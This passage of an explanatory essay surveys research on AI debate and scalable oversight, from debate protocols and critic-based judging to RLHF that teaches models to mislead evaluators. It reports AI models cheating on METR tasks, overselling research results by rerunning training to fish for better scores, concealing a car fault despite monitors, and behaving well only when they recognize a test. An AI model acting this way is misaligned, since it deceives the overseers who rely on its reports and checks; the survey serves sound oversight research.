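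Suppose Alice's answer is false because one of her ten sub-claims is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would probably challenge a true one and lose. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each is 90 percent likely to be true. Whichever she picks is probably true, so his estimate is only 10 percentage points off and she gains little. If she repeats the trick in the next round, his error will be at most one percentage point.

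But a dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest argument. If all ten sub-claims are true, he can still insist that one is false, so Alice's answer is wrong. Each of his estimates for the sub-claims will be only 10 points off, even though he is completely wrong about the answer. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that still holds if one sub-claim is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10. Their example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 whether there are 30 studies or 3,000. To deny the conclusion outright, Bob would have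 to claim that the favorable studies have, on average, at least a 25 percent chance of being wrong, which is a large enough error for Alice to exploit.

If the argument breaks down over d levels, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. For any strategy she might use, there is also a strategy for Bob that limits her average score to:

(probability that her answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + a small error

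She therefore has an incentive to answer correctly. These results depend on several assumptions:

- Alice can find a stable argument and knows the answer to every sub-claim in it.
- People judge the last step correctly.
- Each round has only a few sub-claims, because the work Bob must do grows exponentially with their number.
- Training finds the strategies that the proof says exist. Bob's needs only moderately more computing power than Alice's, but the method the proof uses to construct it requires knowing the right answers already.

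If Alice can't find a stable argument, she may lose even when she is right, but giving a false answer still doesn't benefit her. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one wrong step can invalidate them, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could use Lean for mathematical sub-claims and debate for the rest. They revised the paper in July 2026 after finding that an error in the original definition of stability had undermined the main theorem.

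The guarantee applies to average scores over many debates, so it is more useful for training an AI system than for deciding whether to believe it on one occasion. A patient who watched a single such debate could still see the wrong side win.

### Debate compared with consultancy

Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single strong party argues for an answer before the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short, verified quotations. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter.

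The judges' mistakes had different causes in debates and consultancies. In debates, 46 percent of the mistakes involved an honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancies, 52 percent involved the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. More skilled debaters should miss less, whereas more skilled consultants should be better at hiding evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

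Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, again with passages that the judge couldn't see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that in their study, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants but were right less often. Persuasive skill seems less dangerous when someone equally skilled can reply.

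Debate can easily help a judge who cannot see the passage a question is about, since a debater may only need to find the right quotation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge could see everything, the judge did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone.

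Consultancy is also easy to outperform if researchers assign the consultant's answer at random, since a judge who always agrees will be right only half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. Judges then found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When a debater chose its answer and faced an opponent, judges accepted right choices slightly less often than they did with a consultant, but wrong ones much less often.

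### When criticism helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps a judge who can see everything. In their version, a proposer solves a problem and defends its solution, and a critic says whether it agrees. Neither has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

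Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a weaker model judging a stronger one, on 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. On the puzzles, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5 percent by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5 percent. They scored judges out of 100 using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' responses to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution itself.

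| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | None | 82% | 31% |
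| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | None | 67% | 53% |

The size of the first gain depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the criticism as a claim to check, not as testimony. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two. In all five pairs, the debaters were better at checking solutions than at finding them, so that advantage alone was not enough.

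A judge who takes a critic's word has only indirect evidence, and its value depends on how reliable the critic is. But if the critic says a program fails when two of its inputs are equal, the judge can work through that case. If the program does fail, it is wrong whatever the critic's ability or motives. The study can't show whether a judge who trusted a much better critic without checking would do as well, because no pair had that combination. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

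Letting the debaters reply to each other had no measurable effect. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed 94 to 99 percent of the time with judges who saw the full debate. This may be because an objection to a program or puzzle solution is often narrow enough to check immediately. A dispute about whether a patient needs surgery might take more rounds to narrow down.

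### Training with a critic

These experiments tested finished models, but Irving and colleagues wanted to use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model judged its answers correct. Without a critic, it learned to get the weaker model to approve wrong answers, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

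In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize its own solutions and earned a reward when the judge rejected them. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded it for answers they knew to be right. The model's accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer who can't measure accuracy won't know when to stop training.

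In preliminary runs, however, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers fixed this by penalizing criticisms over a limit of 50 to 150 words, though the limits may also have kept critics from explaining good objections. Adding a critic doesn't remove a judge's weaknesses, and the critic can exploit them as easily as the proposer can.

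### Human judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or a consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Among people who already held mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 percent. Consultants tended to make people more confident, whether their judgments were right or wrong.

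Carro and colleagues ran five experiments, with 507 people in total, on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Each judge picked one of two statements, read an exchange in which Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and picked again. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the exchange to 57.6 percent after it. In the consultancy experiment, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance.

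The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the judges started out worse than guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and in a group that small, 57.6 percent isn't clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but weaker evidence that people can rely on the verdict.

Judges who were more confident were right more often. Of the post-debate judgments that Carro and colleagues pooled, 61 percent were right, compared with 75 percent among judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Combining votes in small groups and giving confident judges more weight produced 65 percent accuracy. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

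The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. When the researchers gave the judges no beliefs beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so debate could correct fewer mistakes and had more chances to mislead them.

### An adviser on the listener's side

A debate needs two parties who argue in front of a judge, but someone chatting with a persuasive AI system usually hears from only one. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave the listener an adviser, a second language model called a "warden" that reads the conversation and privately warns the listener of possible manipulation. The warden can't block messages or communicate with the other model.

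In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with help from an AI system: whom to hire, which files a coding assistant could access, which business strategy to present, and where to invest. In two of the four conversations, the system had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. It achieved that goal 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business strategy. For hiring, it was 19 points, which could be due to chance.

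The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a weaker model than the one it monitored, Gemini 3 Flash. Recognizing manipulation may be easier than carrying it out, particularly for an adviser who isn't the target. In simulations where language models also played the listeners, wardens much weaker than the manipulator still reduced its success rate by an average of 21 points.

Wardens also gave false alarms. When the AI system was honest, people with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the decision it was meant to help them reach. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths for manipulation. If losing good advice is as harmful as following bad advice, then by these averages a warden is worth having only when at least one AI system in five is trying to manipulate people. That may overstate the harm wardens do, since some people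 who refused to share a folder offered the specific files instead. A warden would also be worth having at lower rates of manipulation if being misled could cost someone their savings.

### When both sides are wrong about the same thing

A critic can't expose a mistake it would also make. Suppose a critic approves 95 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, which would raise a judge's confidence from 50 to 83 percent. Now suppose half of the proposer's wrong answers come from false beliefs that the critic shares. The critic approves all of those and 20 percent of the rest, or 60 percent of wrong answers overall. The ratio drops to about 1.6, and the judge should be only 61 percent confident.

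Using the same model for both sides makes the debaters equally able, but it also gives them the same gaps in knowledge, so there is a serious risk that the critic will miss the proposer's errors. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, critics who made mistakes mostly approved wrong answers and seldom invented objections to right ones. A critic from another developer might share fewer of the proposer's errors, but it might also be weaker, and models trained on much of the same text may still have many false beliefs in common.

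The parties may also want the same thing. The surgeon and the physiotherapist both wanted the patient to choose some treatment, so neither would tell her that she might recover without any. Debate is meant to prevent this by giving the agents directly opposed rewards. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both agents when they seem honest, because they could then agree on the same lie. Opposed rewards work only if the agents care more about winning than about any aim they share. In one of their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that training could override instructions to misbehave. But an aim that a model had already acquired might be harder to override.

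Finally, a debater may be unable to correct a false claim that the judge already believes. If Alice opens with such a claim, Bob may have to refute it with premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, which helps if the judges make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this with panels of seven AI judges who discussed a debate after reading it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent. In panels drawn from five different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent.

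## Overseeing systems more capable than their overseers

Developers rely on weaker judges in ordinary training as well as in debates, because they reward AI models for answers that people approve of. Scalable oversight covers methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the supervised system is more capable than the supervisor. The worry behind it is an argument in four steps:

1. Training rewards work that evaluators approve of.
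2. On hard tasks, evaluators often can't tell good work from work that only looks good.
3. Training on those tasks therefore teaches models, in part, to produce work that looks good.
4. The problem gets worse as models become more capable than their evaluators.

The third step depends on whether it is easier for a model to learn to be right or to seem right. Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, and evaluators approve 90 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. They approve 65 percent overall. If the model learns to get 60 percent right, approval rises to 70 percent. Approval also rises to 70 percent if the model gets no more answers right but learns to make its wrong answers convincing enough that evaluators approve half of them. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which has happened.

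### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to give long or confident answers high ratings, the reward model will probably give them high scores too.

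Some tasks can be graded without anyone's approval. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Developers can likewise run tests on a program or have Lean check a proof, and reward the model only if the program or proof passes. The first premise seems false for these tasks.

A model can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the work, so these checks don't remove the problem of overseeing it. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In some cases, Sol obtained information about the expected answers that it wasn't supposed to see. METR thinks the wording of its instructions may have affected how often Sol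 cheated, and the tests can't show whether training caused the cheating.

### Is checking easier than doing the work?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, argued that evaluators are better placed than the second premise suggests, because evaluation is easier than generation. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would make this true of a large class of formal problems. It is also true of many products. For example, people who could never build a smartphone can tell which of two they prefer.

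Leike thinks the principle holds for academic research too, and also says so in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If he is right, AI systems could do most of the research on making AI safe, and people could concentrate on judging that research. His evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that has had two committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. The committees still agreed on 77 percent of decisions.

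*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiments as a reason to distrust peer review, because a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. That figure and the 77 percent agreement rate are both accurate, and together they imply that each committee accepted only about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that accepted that many at random would have agreed nearly two-thirds of the time. The reviewers did better than that, but by less than "77 percent" suggests, and they may have agreed partly because they shared tastes.

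John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that checking a solution is in general easier than finding one. He points out that the intuition comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. As a counterexample, he gives the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is easy to do, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. An evaluator could reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, but this fails if someone has deliberately written one that only looks as if it will.

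Leike and Wentworth are each right about some tasks. Suppose an AI system reports that a program crashes when a customer leaves the name field empty. Someone who would never have found this bug can still check the report by leaving the field empty, as Leike would expect. But suppose the AI system wrote the program and a reviewer wants to know whether it has any hidden flaws. A dishonest author needs to hide only one flaw, so the reviewer has to rule out every possible one, and Wentworth is right about this task. Leike accepts this exception, saying that reviewers who can't safely run the code might find it easier to rewrite it themselves than to find the flaw.

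A second AI system could report the flaw, so that the reviewer would only have to confirm it, which is easier than finding it. But as with the search for mistakes in Masullo's proof, finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding a flaw. Reviewers can't easily learn how often the system misses flaws, because they never hear about most of the flaws that they missed too.

*Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* suggests that some parts of AI safety research are easier to evaluate than others, so people might safely delegate those parts first. For the harder parts, a critic quoted in *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that selecting for strategies that look promising to human reviewers also selects for strategies that fool them.

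### Training a model to convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the third step with two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. Hired evaluators judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for a reading question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

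The researchers tried two reward models for reading, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on chatbot users' general preferences.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate before training | Error rate after training | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
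| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after training, although hardly any more were correct. When the model was trained with the specialized reward, their judgments were less accurate than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy.

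Evaluators in a pilot study relied on a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. These programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators depend even more on their tests.

The reading results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases wasn't enough to answer the question. They fixed both faults, switched to a newer model and repeated the training with the general reward. This time, the model's accuracy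 rose from 49 to 72 percent.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or retest the specialized reward. They also found shortened texts in the programming experiment, but they write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of that experiment's result. In a reply included in the same post, Wen and colleagues argue that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either.

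The repaired experiment fits the four-step argument fairly well. A reward model that isn't given the story is an extreme example of an evaluator that can't tell good work from bad. Once the reward model was given the story, the model being trained could earn approval by being right. But when Chandna and colleagues removed the story again and kept the newer model, its accuracy stayed near chance rather than falling, so the original decline must have had other causes too. The experiments also don't show how often evaluators in ordinary training are as badly informed as that first reward model.

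In the 2026 experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a model also learned to get a weaker judge to accept wrong answers. But that judge was another model, so the programming result remains the best evidence here that such training can mislead people.

### Research reports that oversell

AI companies want AI systems to take over much of AI research, so it matters whether people can trust the systems' reports. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialized chips to invent a better way to train a model. It then compared their methods with one that people had recently published and neither model had seen.

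Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for the extra time it took. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, yet both models' reports implied success.

Part of the trick was to repeat almost the same training many times. If a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will typically be almost two points above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognized that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating the training "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own.

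Both reports also described in detail methods that did little, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they built on. Owen and Bye say the reports weren't directly untrue. A reader could therefore have checked every sentence and still come away with the wrong impression. Epoch had to examine every result, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their AI agents hid or misrepresented results. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked researchers who wrote the original papers to review the agents' versions. The reviewers scored these 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with more impressive claims and dropped them when experiments failed. But they still drew conclusions stronger than their evidence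 supported. After a few unsuccessful attempts to find a useful signal inside a model, one agent concluded that there was none.

The two studies used different models and tasks. Epoch's agents had a target score to beat, and reruns could inflate their own scores. Kirgis's agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and they responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The reviewers may therefore have kept them more honest. Neither study compared the models before and after training, so neither can show that training for approval caused the overselling.

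The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a hint that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting their early drafts.

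### How fast the gap grows

The fourth premise isn't obvious, because evaluators can use better AI tools as models improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. They then estimated how often the guard would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher in general ability. On this scale, which comes from chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven.

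| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success rates generally fall further as the capability gap grows.

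These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted guard checks a slightly stronger system, which then becomes the next guard. Suppose the strongest system is 800 points above the first guard, the game gives a guard a 600-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and guards and opponents both gain one point of skill for each point of general ability.

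| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 95% | 65% |

Each step is safer if it is smaller, but smaller steps mean more of them, and a failure at any one makes the whole chain fail. The calculation also assumes that a system that has passed inspection will oversee the next one honestly.

The trend differed between games. In most of the debates, judges improved with general ability while debaters' success stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped attackers much more than guards, but stronger attackers were mainly better at writing flaws that worked. Guards were no more likely to miss a working flaw if a stronger model had written it.

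Engels and colleagues used models that are now old and told them to cheat. They measured general ability by scores from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer, so the scores may partly reflect how good an answer looks.

Other work supports the fourth premise more directly. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Yang and colleagues in which strong models deceived weak supervisors more as the gap in ability grew. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, which also makes it harder to know how large the gap is.

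### Making answers easier to check

One remedy is to reward models for work that a weaker evaluator can follow. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with grade-school mathematics. They trained a small verifier to recognize correct solutions. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

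The method requires the developer to know the right answers during training. It also assumes a model that learned to be clear and honest on those problems will stay that way on problems nobody can solve. A reader who sees only a clear solution can't tell which kind of prover wrote it.

Newer systems don't always write clearly either. Kirgis and colleagues found their agents' first papers so hard to understand that they asked for a rewrite, and the reviewers still complained about the prose.

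### Counting on good behavior to carry over

Developers could also train models on tasks they can check and hope that the models behave as well on tasks they can't check. There is some encouraging evidence for this. Coffey and colleagues cite work by Burns and others in which strong models trained by weaker ones outperformed their supervisors, so a model doesn't have to copy all of its supervisor's mistakes.

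A model that recognizes a test can behave well just for the test, like a mechanic who knows which jobs an inspector will examine. Suppose a bad system always behaves well when it recognizes a test and misbehaves half the time when it doesn't. If it fails to recognize ten of 100 tests, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, so a perfect record is strong evidence that a system isn't bad in this way. If it fails to recognize only one, it has an even chance of passing them all, and the likelihood ratio in favor of a well-behaved system drops from 1,024 to 2. More tests won't help much unless some of them look like real use.

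Coffey and colleagues had AI agents sell a used car to AI buyers and told the sellers to hide its failing transmission. Sellers changed their behavior when they knew that a monitor might read their reasoning, but they still concealed the fault.

### Finding out what the system knows

A model that writes a misleading report may have information that would show the report is misleading. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting at such information eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond that people can see only through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have information showing that the diamond is gone, even though the people see nothing wrong.

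The owners want to train the system to report what it knows, but they can only train it on cases where they know the answer themselves. In those cases, a system that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that predicts what people will believe, so the evidence fits both equally well, as it does with Goodman's green and grue emeralds.

Leike suggested measuring part of the problem by comparing how well a model recognizes flawed answers, after training for that purpose, with how well it points out the flaws when asked. A large difference would mean that the model can detect flaws it doesn't mention. In 2022 he reported that the difference was surprisingly small, though it didn't shrink in larger models. Researchers can measure this difference only if someone knows which answers are flawed.

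Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Some train probes, small programs that check this activity for signs of deception. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. That model's internal activity may not have encoded that its programs were wrong, in which case the probe had nothing to find.

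Overseers can also read a model's chain of thought, which is how Epoch learned that the reruns were deliberate. This works only while the model keeps writing down what it is really doing.

The overseer must also be able to use what she learns. In Coffey and colleagues' experiment, a small model read the seller's reasoning and warned the buyer when the seller was hiding something. Buyers walked away more often, but weaker buyers frequently accepted a bad deal even after a warning.

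### Formal checks on what a system did

Some questions about an AI system's behavior can be reduced to simple facts. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model breaks a user's instructions into small questions and answers them from the record of what an agent did. A program that checks logical formulas then determines whether the agent followed the instructions. In the paper's example, the user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel booking that starts on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight for $450 and a hotel for $300. The total is within budget, but the agent fails because the flight arrives on March 16 and the hotel booking starts on March 15.

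The method was on average 16.6 percent more accurate than having a language model judge the whole record. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, it detected deception with over 90 percent accuracy in agents ten times that size. Agents that used its feedback to revise their work improved from 70.7 to 99.8 percent in three rounds.

Zhou and colleagues describe the final check as immune to persuasion because it ignores the agent's explanations. But a language model still has to extract many of the facts and help turn the user's wishes into formulas. If a verdict depends on ten facts and the model gets each right 98 percent of the time, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one is wrong.

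The formula can also be wrong, as in the Paris example. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the arrival day, but the formula only rules out an earlier start. A booking from March 18 would pass and leave the traveler without a hotel for two nights.

The accuracy figures also depend on AI judgment. To decide which verdicts were correct, Zhou and colleagues took a majority vote of three leading models. If those models all miss the same kind of deception, a judge that also misses it will score higher than one that catches it.
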